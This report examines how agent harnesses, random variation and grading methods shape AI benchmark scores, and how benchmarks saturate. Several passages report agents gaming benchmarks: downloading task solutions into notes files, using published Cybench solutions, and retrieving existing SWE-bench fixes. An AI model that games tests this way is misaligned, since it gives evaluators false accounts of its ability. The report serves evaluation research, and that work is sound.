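Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails its tests. The harness assembles the model's input from the instructions, the tool descriptions and whatever history it keeps. If it drops old messages, the model may lose an error report from twenty steps earlier. The harness also determines whether the model gets a dedicated file editor or only a command line. It runs the model's tool calls and returns the output, which it may shorten. If a call is malformed, one harness may return an error message and let the model try again, while another ends the run. A harness may also accept the model's first claim to have finished or make it run the tests again.

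Wang, Zhao and Ding measured the effects of three such mechanisms by switching them off one at a time in their own harness. Without summaries of old messages, Qwen3.6-35B's score on tasks in simulated hospital websites fell from 0.44 to 0.05, because the history outgrew the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. They had set the limit low to cause this; at the models' normal limits, summarising began in only 2–5% of runs. Removing the planning tool cut GPT-OSS-120B's score on the same tasks from 0.18 to about zero and its median run from 176.5 turns to 63, but had no clear effect on Qwen's score. When the tools were hidden behind a search function, Qwen found the right tool but then called it directly by name, which the harness rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, and Qwen used three times as many tokens to reach the same score.

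### Model, harness and chance

For their main experiment, Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. The harnesses included Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every model had the same server setup, context window and one-hour limit throughout. If $\bar{y}_{mh\sigma}$ is the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on repeat $\sigma$, then

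$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

The terms are the overall average, the effect of the model, the effect of the harness, how well that harness suits that model, and chance variation between repeats. Squaring each effect and adding up the squares gives the amount of the total variation it accounts for. On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the fit between the two for 12% and chance for 18%.

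These shares varied by task. When agents had to find a fact in a long patient history, the harness and its fit with the model together accounted for 40%. On clinical data workflows, where success was rare, chance accounted for 40% and the model for 36%, so a single run there is weak evidence about either the model or the harness.

On calculation and retrieval tasks, harnesses mostly differed in how often the agent delivered an answer. In eight of ten comparisons, scores on the questions every harness answered differed by only 0.02 to 0.06, whereas answer rates differed by up to 0.54. Qwen ran out of time in 50 of its 96 calculation runs in a harness called ZeroClaw. No harness was best overall, and only two of the 20 leads were clear enough to rule out chance in the choice of tasks.

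### Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench gives an agent an instruction and a command line in a sealed environment, then runs hidden tests on the result. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine entries from the benchmark's version 2.0 leaderboard that all use Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode, a harness from a company of the same name. The benchmark's own harness, Terminus 2, scored 62.9%. Gorinova and her co-authors all work at Tessl, an agent-tools company, so they have a commercial interest in showing that harnesses matter.

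Both ends of that range need qualifying. At the top, *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a personal blog post by qepo17 (2026), listed ForgeCode at 81.8% on 2 April. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later reported that ForgeCode's agent had several times downloaded a task's solution and copied it into the notes file it writes at the start of a run. They changed those attempts' scores to zero, which may explain the lower figure of 79.8%. Without ForgeCode, the best harness in the list scored 75.3%, still 17 points above Claude Code.

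Some of the failures that put Claude Code at the bottom of the range came from faulty tasks. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. In one, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query but the tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points from the repairs, the most of any pairing of harness and model tested. Most other pairings also gained, so the 12.1 points can't simply be subtracted from the 22-point range.

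Time limits also affect the score gap between harnesses. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who include the lead developer of the repaired version, found in *Benchmarks as Software* that 68% of failed runs in Claude Code had hit the time limit, compared with 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, though the two harnesses ran different models. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to five points. The model could solve most of the same tasks in either harness, but it was slower in Terminus 2. The slower speed matters to a user waiting for a repair, but it doesn't mean the agent can't do the work.

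Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for the repaired version gives a cleaner comparison, because a member of the team ran every entry:

| Model | In its maker's harness (%) | In Terminus 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 | 74.4 |

The first five models scored up to 5.2 points higher in their makers' harnesses, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points lower. The newer Gemini model beats the older one in Google's harness but trails it in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so that reversal could be chance, though the 8.1-point drop probably isn't. These gaps are far smaller than 22 points, probably in part because the table leaves out the specialised harnesses that other companies had tuned and submitted.

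### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to earlier SWE-bench tests of software repair. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The paper takes both figures from Morph (2026), a company that sells a search tool for coding agents. The 45.9% comes from a leaderboard run by Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, which released the benchmark. Quesma (2026) lists the 55.4% as self-reported. The 9.5-point difference therefore reflects a change of tester as well as harness, along with any other settings that changed.

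The six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in Scale's harness, so the difference between one model's scores in two harnesses was about twice the difference between the highest and lowest of those six scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use comparisons like this to argue that, for long tasks and frontier models of similar ability, the choice of harness often matters as much as the choice of model, or more. They also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software repairs in a specialised harness and 34% in a general one.

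They also say that an experiment would refute the thesis if it varied models and harnesses independently, on long tasks with comparable models, and found that the model mattered more. *MedicalHarness* varies both independently, and changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness on all four kinds of task. But its open models weren't at the frontier and differed widely in ability, which increases the model's relative effect. When Wang, Zhao and Ding looked only at the three models in their main table, the harness mattered more on the retrieval tasks. The relative effect of model and harness depends on which ones are compared, so neither study gives a percentage that applies to other leaderboards.

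### Forgetting on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with humans. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, originally ran every model in a deliberately generic harness.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a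 sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the mismatch between the harness's format and the model's training had lowered the score.

By September ARC Prize was publishing results for two setups. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, using features the model's developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at each of the model's reasoning settings:

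| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The benchmark is saturated in one harness but separates settings of a single model by up to 45 points in the other. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. OpenAI wrote on its launch page that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and gave only the 99.9% score in that passage.

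The gap remained when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's scores for it as 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the one adapted to OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Claude was therefore ahead by nearly nine points on the standard setup. Comparing its 79% with GPT-6.2's 100% would reverse the order, but those scores come from different setups.

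An adapted harness can also help models from companies other than OpenAI. Strands Agents reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in Strands' open-source agent kit, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. Strands was promoting the kit and ran the test itself, so this is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's paired runs.

### When the harness does the work

A harness can also make different models look the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable online service. The agent must fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the resulting list. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8.

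The harness did nearly all of this work. It fetched the pages, retried the failures, cleaned the records and submitted them, while the model only filled in a few blanks. The scorer was also flawed, because it checked the form of the submission but never compared the records with the correct ones. An invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

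Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then repaired each fault alone and both together, using seven models. Correcting only the scorer left every model tied, because they all submitted the same harness-made file. Giving the models the work without correcting the scorer didn't help either, because the old scorer still gave a failed submission most of its points for presentation. When the researchers did both, scores spread out. The new metric, $F_1$, is high only if a submission contains most of the true records and few false ones. In the full set of eight models, Claude Fable 5 reached 0.974, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero.

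Those zeros don't prove that the two weaker models made bad decisions about errors and duplicates. In the new harness a model also had to write out the whole cleaned list itself, and some may have failed at that chore. ComtradeBench is also a small, artificial test, and few benchmarks are likely to have both faults so completely. But the study gives a condition that applies to any agent benchmark. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the decisions a benchmark is supposed to test and $D_{\text{model}}$ the decisions its harness leaves to the model. The score is evidence about the model only if

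$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

If a benchmark is testing an ability that includes retrying after an error, the harness should not retry for the model. If it does, the evaluator can either let the model decide whether to retry or describe the score as the performance of the model and harness together.

The researchers also checked τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents whose scoring does take outcomes into account. Switching among its four built-in harnesses still shifted one model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking of models.

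### Closed-book tests with the book open

Tools also change what a test measures if it was written for a model answering from memory. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions intended to be unanswerable by a quick internet search. In the January 2025 paper that introduced it, by Phan and colleagues, the best model scored 8% without tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Models improved greatly in between, but some of the difference comes from the tools. A question about an obscure inscription tests whether a model with a search engine can find and understand the relevant scholarship, and a long calculation tests whether a model with a code interpreter can write the right program. Scores with and without tools therefore belong in separate columns.

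Agents can also use their tools to look up the answers. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own evaluations for such cases. Its tests included Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions in which the agent must find a secret string. Past competitors had published many of the solutions. GPT-5 used a published solution in three instances and o3 in one, and CAISI found no cases among the other models. On SWE-bench Verified, where the actual fix is in a later version of the software, o3 looked up the fix in two of 498 tasks. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. It also found many more failed attempts to cheat than successful ones.

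Cursor, which sells a coding agent, studied Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. gmagazine reports that in 63% of its successful repairs, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the internet and the software's version history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, by 20.7 points, so the study wasn't simply an advertisement.

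If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, that is about 55% of all the tasks, yet blocking retrieval lowered its score by only 14 points. On these figures, the model could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieval, and looked up the answers because they were available. Blocking the internet might also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation, in which case the true share is higher.

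Cutting off internet access would keep agents from looking up solutions, but it would also take away tools that working programmers use. Terminal-Bench's version 3.0 keeps the internet open and tells agents not to look for solutions to the specific task, which its developers call "surprisingly effective". They also run the hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent can't reach. The instruction only works if the model follows it, and it doesn't stop a harness's maker from putting the answers in the harness. The Terminal-Bench team removed one company, OpenBlock, from an earlier leaderboard for storing encrypted solutions in its agent's program file.

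### One harness for everyone, or the whole system

Evaluators disagree about whether to run every model in the same harness. The Center for AI Safety, which maintains a public dashboard of model scores, favors a shared harness. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it runs all models in Terminus 2, with only a command line, so that no developer benefits from a specially built harness. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness for the same reason and also argues that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with a minimal interface.

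Others want to score the system people actually use. Gorinova and colleagues argue that a coding agent in practice combines a model, harness, environment and feedback, and that scoring the model alone measures something nobody deploys. OpenAI likewise recommends tests that use the settings in its own products. Both have commercial reasons to prefer this approach, but the argument doesn't depend on those reasons, because a company choosing a coding agent has little use for the model's score in a harness it will never run.

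A shared harness also doesn't affect all models equally. Compared with its score in its maker's harness, GPT-5.5 scores five points lower in Terminus 2, while Gemini 3 Pro scores eight points higher. A generic design can also become outdated as models change. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked newer features. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it "significantly upgraded" its own standard harness in February 2026, so differences between its earlier and later scores can't be attributed to the models alone.

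A system score alone doesn't show what produced it. If a new agent scores ten points higher than last year's, the cause could be a better model, a better harness, a longer time limit or a solution the agent found online. Gorinova and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want leaderboards to require the exact versions of the model, harness, environment and dataset, plus at least one run that changes something other than the model.

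Zhang, Xu and colleagues allow two ways of comparing models. Evaluators can fix one harness and state that the ranking holds only for that harness, or they can run every model in several harnesses and report how much each factor contributes. The second is much more informative but multiplies the cost, and a single pass through ARC-AGI-3 already costs tens of thousands of dollars. ARC Prize publishes one result from a shared harness and one from an adapted harness, which is a reasonable compromise. The shared score supports comparisons between developers, the adapted score is closer to what a customer will get, and a large gap between them shows that the shared harness is limiting the model's performance.

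Running each model in its developer's harness isn't always possible. In the first results for Terminal-Bench 3.0, OpenAI's models ran in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, and the best model from each company scored about 34%. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 scored 5.1%, but it ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. It's impossible to tell from these scores how much of the 29-point gap is due to the model rather than the harness.

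## Saturation measured across many benchmarks

The 29-point gap between GLM 5.2 and the leading agents on Terminal-Bench 3.0 is too large to be chance. On many older benchmarks, the leading models score within a point or two of one another, and chance may explain the whole difference. Developers and researchers seldom check whether it does. According to Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Surveys of many benchmarks are needed to find out how common the problem is and which benchmarks have it.

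### Why a test loses information near its ceiling

Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, estimates how difficult each question is along with how able each test-taker is. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply its standard two-parameter model to language models. Let $\theta$ be a model's ability, $b$ a question's difficulty and $a$ its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. The chance of a right answer is

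$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

and the information that the question gives about the model's ability is

$$I = a^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

The second formula gives $I$ as the square of the signal divided by the noise. The signal is the rate at which $p$ rises with ability, $a\,p(1-p)$, and the noise is the variance of one right-or-wrong answer, $p(1-p)$.

A question's information peaks at $a^2/4$, when the model's probability $p$ of answering correctly is 0.5. At $p = 0.95$ the information is $0.0475a^2$, about a fifth as much, so an evaluator needs about five times as many such questions for the same precision. At $p = 0.99$ the evaluator needs about 25 times as many.

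Suppose a test has 500 questions, each with $a = 1$. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, a rise of 0.2 in ability lifts its expected score by 5.0 percentage points, more than twice the standard error of 2.2 points. If the model starts at 95%, the same rise lifts its score by only 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of 1.0. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that gets 5% of the questions right is just as hard to measure.

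Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which reduces the loss of information. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 134 systems on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark gave 2.3 times as much information about a median system as about one in the top ten. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, leaving 164 tasks that distinguish among them.

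One possible repair for a saturated benchmark is to delete the tasks that every leading system solves. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they rescored the top thirty systems on the 209 tasks that still separated the top twenty. The spread of scores more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but none of the 29 pairs of neighbouring systems differed significantly in a statistical test. This is because a task that both systems in a pair solve had never affected the comparison between them.

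A question that is useless for the best models can still be informative about weaker ones. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run, the most informative questions in HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, were very easy at the start and very hard at the end. They therefore propose choosing questions to suit each model's estimated ability.

Safety benchmarks saturate too, as ability tests do. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that models answered most items safely on two of its benchmarks, Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafety. Similarly, seven of eight models refused at least 89% of harmful requests in the plain chat refusal tests.

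### An index for 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of saturation in language-model benchmarks. It covers 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them drawn from the reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Saturation is treated separately from stagnation, in which the leading models are statistically indistinguishable but still score well below the ceiling.

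Their index uses the best score on a leaderboard, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, both as fractions. It first estimates the standard error of the difference between them:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is an "effective" number of questions, which Akhtar and colleagues set to the square root of the real number $n$. The index is then

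$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$R$ is the gap between the two models, measured in standard errors. If they tie, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. As the gap grows, $S$ falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when $S$ is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. On this scale, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high.

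The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't measure how close the models are to the true ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers update its questions regularly, had an $S$ of 0.99 although the leading models scored about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, so their 29 saturated benchmarks include at least one that the models had not solved.

Other definitions classify benchmarks differently, so a statement that half of all benchmarks are saturated means little without its definition. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. By that rule, 27 of the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported were saturated, and 60% of the rest dated from 2025. The share is again about half, but the rule would count a test as saturated even when the leading models ranged from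 81% to 95% on it, and would not count LiveBench, at 79%. For robot manipulation, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) requires the best system to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. Benchmarks that were hard when released reached that point 7 to 21 months later.

### How far the classes depend on one choice

Imagine a benchmark with 500 tasks on which the best model scores 80.9% and the fifth best 79.0%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so

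$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.809 \times 0.191 + 0.790 \times 0.210}{22.4}} \approx 0.120$$

The gap of 0.019 is 0.16 standard errors, so $S$ is about 0.98, which is very high saturation. With all 500 tasks in the formula, the standard error falls to 0.025, the gap becomes 0.75 standard errors, and $S$ falls to about 0.57. This moves the benchmark down two classes, to moderate, with the same models and scores.

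Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and very low values of $S$. The square root may also roughly allow for noise that the formula leaves out, such as differences in prompts or harnesses between leaderboard scores. But sampling theory does not justify counting 500 questions as 22, or 10,000 as 100.

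Switching to the full number of questions raises $S$ to the power $\sqrt{n}$. Akhtar and colleagues publish the figures for five benchmarks, from which the last column below follows:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model (points) | $S$ with $\sqrt{n}$ | $S$ with full $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (borderline high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
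| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

The order of the five stays the same, but three of them move by two classes or more. Akhtar and colleagues found much the same pattern when they checked all 60 benchmarks. The two versions of the index gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same class. Their ranking from more to less saturated is therefore fairly solid, but the count of 29 depends heavily on the square root.

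The class names can also mislead. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as statistically alike if the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors, and the index falls to 0.02 at that gap. The "low" class runs from 0.01 to 0.3, so across most of it the first and fifth models are still indistinguishable by that criterion. MATH-500 would count as low with the full number of questions, although its leading models would be only 1.4 standard errors apart.

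Results for each question allow a better test, because evaluators can compare two models on exactly the questions where they differ. Liu and colleagues used this test on SWE-bench Verified and found that it could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. The same test separated 14 of 23 pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and systems that range much more widely in ability. Few leaderboards publish results for each question, so Akhtar and colleagues had to work from overall scores.

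### Age, size and private questions

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average $S$ rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that also included test size, answer format, language and other properties.

These figures may understate the effect of a benchmark's age because of how the study selected benchmarks. Benchmarks drawn from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports, and all benchmarks needed a reasonably current leaderboard. A test from 2018 that saturated by 2020 and fell out of use would be missing, so we can't tell from these data whether the real effect is larger.

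The other consistent predictor was size. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula for $S$. If the imaginary benchmark had 50,000 tasks instead of 500 and both models kept their scores, $S$ would fall from 0.98 to 0.78. Building larger tests is still good advice because they measure small differences more precisely, but the correlation adds little evidence for it.

Adding more questions of the same kind can also be an inefficient way to separate systems. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of adjacent systems at the top of SWE-bench Verified would take about 26,000 tasks like the existing 500. About 900 would be enough if the two systems' results differed as often as those of one reference pair do now, and one system solved 60% of the tasks on which they differed. The choice of new tasks therefore matters more than their number.

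Keeping test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers not to rely on it alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if privacy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the private group would then look no better than the public one. The finding shows that private benchmarks can saturate, but it gives almost no information about whether they last longer.

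Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that had resisted saturation. Expert authorship is the only design choice they found promising, though crowdsourced benchmarks tended to be older, which makes the two hard to compare fairly. Multilingual benchmarks also appeared less saturated than English-only ones, but they were on average 16 months younger, which explained most of the difference. Benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated but also about 20 months older.

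### Why answer format matters but does not predict saturation

Akhtar and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks that have fixed answer options with 31 that require free answers, and found no meaningful difference in saturation. (The $p$-value of 0.40 they report with this comparison is for the difference in age between the two groups.) Yet in several experiments, removing the options from the same questions lowered scores by 20 points or more. The findings are compatible because the first is about saturation and the second is about scores.

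$S$ depends on the gap between the leading models' scores, while the experiments measured how high the scores were. If the first- and fifth-ranked models score 92% and 90% on a 500-question multiple-choice test, $S$ is 0.95. If removing the answer options lowers both scores by 20 points, to 72% and 70%, the test is harder, but $S$ rises slightly, to 0.98. A change of format separates models only if it affects some of them more than others. On the agent benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, every reasoning setting of GPT-6 Astra scored above 96% with one harness, but the settings' scores were spread over 45 points with the other.

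The survey also compares different tests, whose designers chose both the difficulty and the format. GSM8K has school word problems that require free answers and are easy for current models, whereas GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions. An experiment that keeps the questions the same and adds or removes options can show that format changes a score, while the survey examines whether free-answer tests as a group have stayed useful for longer.

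With about 30 benchmarks in each group, the survey could also miss a sizeable effect, because a difference of up to roughly 25 percentage points in the share of saturated benchmarks could easily arise by chance. The survey uses "format" to mean only whether the model chooses an answer or writes one. It didn't test log-likelihood scoring against written answers, exams against conversations, or one harness against another, so it can't show whether those changes make a benchmark obsolete.

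### What pass/fail grading throws away

The survey also omits how each benchmark scores an attempt. Pass/fail grading suits multiple-choice questions with one right answer. Agents often produce work that varies in quality, such as programs that run at different speeds, but most agent benchmarks still record only whether the work passed.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) regrades existing benchmark runs. One example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find to an optimisation problem. Its official score separates the top ten models into three tiers, each made up of models that can't reliably be told apart from the tier's leader. Dong and colleagues graded the same runs pass/fail, with the median human contestant as the bar. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and all of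 the top ten fell into one tier, although nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human.

Their alternative gives credit for how far a run beats the bar. Let $J$ be the quantity the task measures, such as speed, $J_{\text{base}}$ a baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ a reference solution, usually from a human expert. A run that fails the basic validity check gets 0, and any other run gets

$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

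Suppose the expert makes a program twice as fast. An agent that matches this speedup gets 1 point, one that makes the program four times as fast gets 2, and one that makes it eight times as fast gets 3. Pass/fail grading would give all three the same mark. The score is logarithmic, so every doubling is worth the same, and it is capped at 3 so that no single task dominates the average.

The next table gives a version of $S$ for the top models under each kind of grading. Dong and colleagues calculated it from the differences between models on each task, so the values aren't directly comparable with those of Akhtar and colleagues. Lower values mean clearer separation between the models.

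| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference (%) | Official score | Pass/fail | Graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 47.8 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster code repositories) | 36.3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| AlgoTune (faster algorithms) | 70.6 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8 | 0.10 (pass/fail) | 0.10 | 0.73 |

Graded credit distinguishes the leading models better than pass/fail does on ALE-Bench, but worse on MLE-bench. Pass/fail already separated the leading models on MLE-bench, and a few extreme results made their graded scores harder to tell apart. SWE-fficiency's continuous score is also worse than pass/fail, because failed tasks dominate its official average. The case for graded credit rests mainly on ALE-Bench, and it is strongest where most leading models already pass.

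Graded credit also requires a quantity to measure, and Dong and colleagues found one in only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one of these, the test times the agent's database query, checks the time against a threshold and then discards it. They found none in samples from SWE-bench Verified and two other agent benchmarks, where a repair either works or doesn't. When they reran 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the measurements, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail, but on a task about optimising a financial portfolio, Opus produced a median speedup of 10.9 times and the other two 1.3 times. The differences on single tasks were large, but the evidence for an overall ranking was weaker because each task was run only three times.

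SWE-bench Verified also has a problem that graded credit can't fix. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted repairs, while neighbouring agents typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. When Dong and colleagues corrected the scores, 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs changed places. About as many did when they deleted the same share of passes at random, so the order of neighbours on the leaderboard was already noise before the correction.

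### When a new kind of model revives a test

Akhtar and colleagues remark that a stagnated benchmark can separate models again after a major change, such as the arrival of reasoning models or models with tools. Under the information formula, a test that every model fails gives as little information as one that every model passes. If a new kind of model starts to solve half the questions, the test becomes informative again.

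The best model in the original MATH paper scored 6.9%. By the time of the survey, the top five models on a 500-problem subset of MATH scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. A new kind of model could make the test useful again when scores were near zero, but not once they are near 100%, because there is almost no room left to measure improvement.

ALE-Bench provides more direct evidence. Dong and colleagues regraded it with a much higher bar, requiring models to beat the contest winner, and split the models by release date. Among the 46 models released by the end of 2025, 89% scored zero on every problem and the top ten were indistinguishable. Among the 95 later models, the top ten split into two tiers, and $S$ fell from 1.00 to 0.08. The regraded test was too hard to be useful until the models improved. The evidence covers one benchmark with some estimated release dates, and it doesn't show whether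 the later models were a new kind or just better.

The result also shows the limits of fixing a saturated test by raising the passing threshold. A threshold that separates older models gives newer ones the same score, and raising it enough to separate the newer ones gives most older models zero. Graded credit separates models over a wider range of ability. However, Dong and colleagues changed only the grading, whereas a real successor benchmark would also have new tasks.

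Sudden rises after a period of little progress were common before chat models existed. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. There was enough data to trace the best score over time in 1,079 cases. The score grew steadily in 460 cases, levelled off early in 378, and stayed nearly flat before rising sharply in 241.

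About 22% of the benchmark histories look like stagnation followed by a breakthrough. But Ott and colleagues tracked only the best score, and a jump by one model doesn't show that the benchmark could distinguish between the others. A flat stretch may also mean that researchers had lost interest. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time, and the study's database contained about a third of the published record-setting results.

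Liu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall on SWE-bench Verified. Only 6% of its tasks distinguished the ten best systems of 2023 from one another. The share rose to 50% for the 2024 group and fell to 33% for the 2025 group. The researchers do not treat this as evidence of growing ability, because some models may have seen the tasks in training.

Scores can also spread out again simply because some models on a leaderboard have search tools and others don't.

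## How three sets of tests were replaced or withdrawn

Survey data can show that leading models' scores have bunched together, but not why people stopped using a particular test. The organisations responsible for the Open LLM Leaderboard, the SWE-bench family and the hacking tests that inform safety decisions published at least some of their reasons for replacing or withdrawing them, and in each case saturation was not the only fault.

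### The Open LLM Leaderboard

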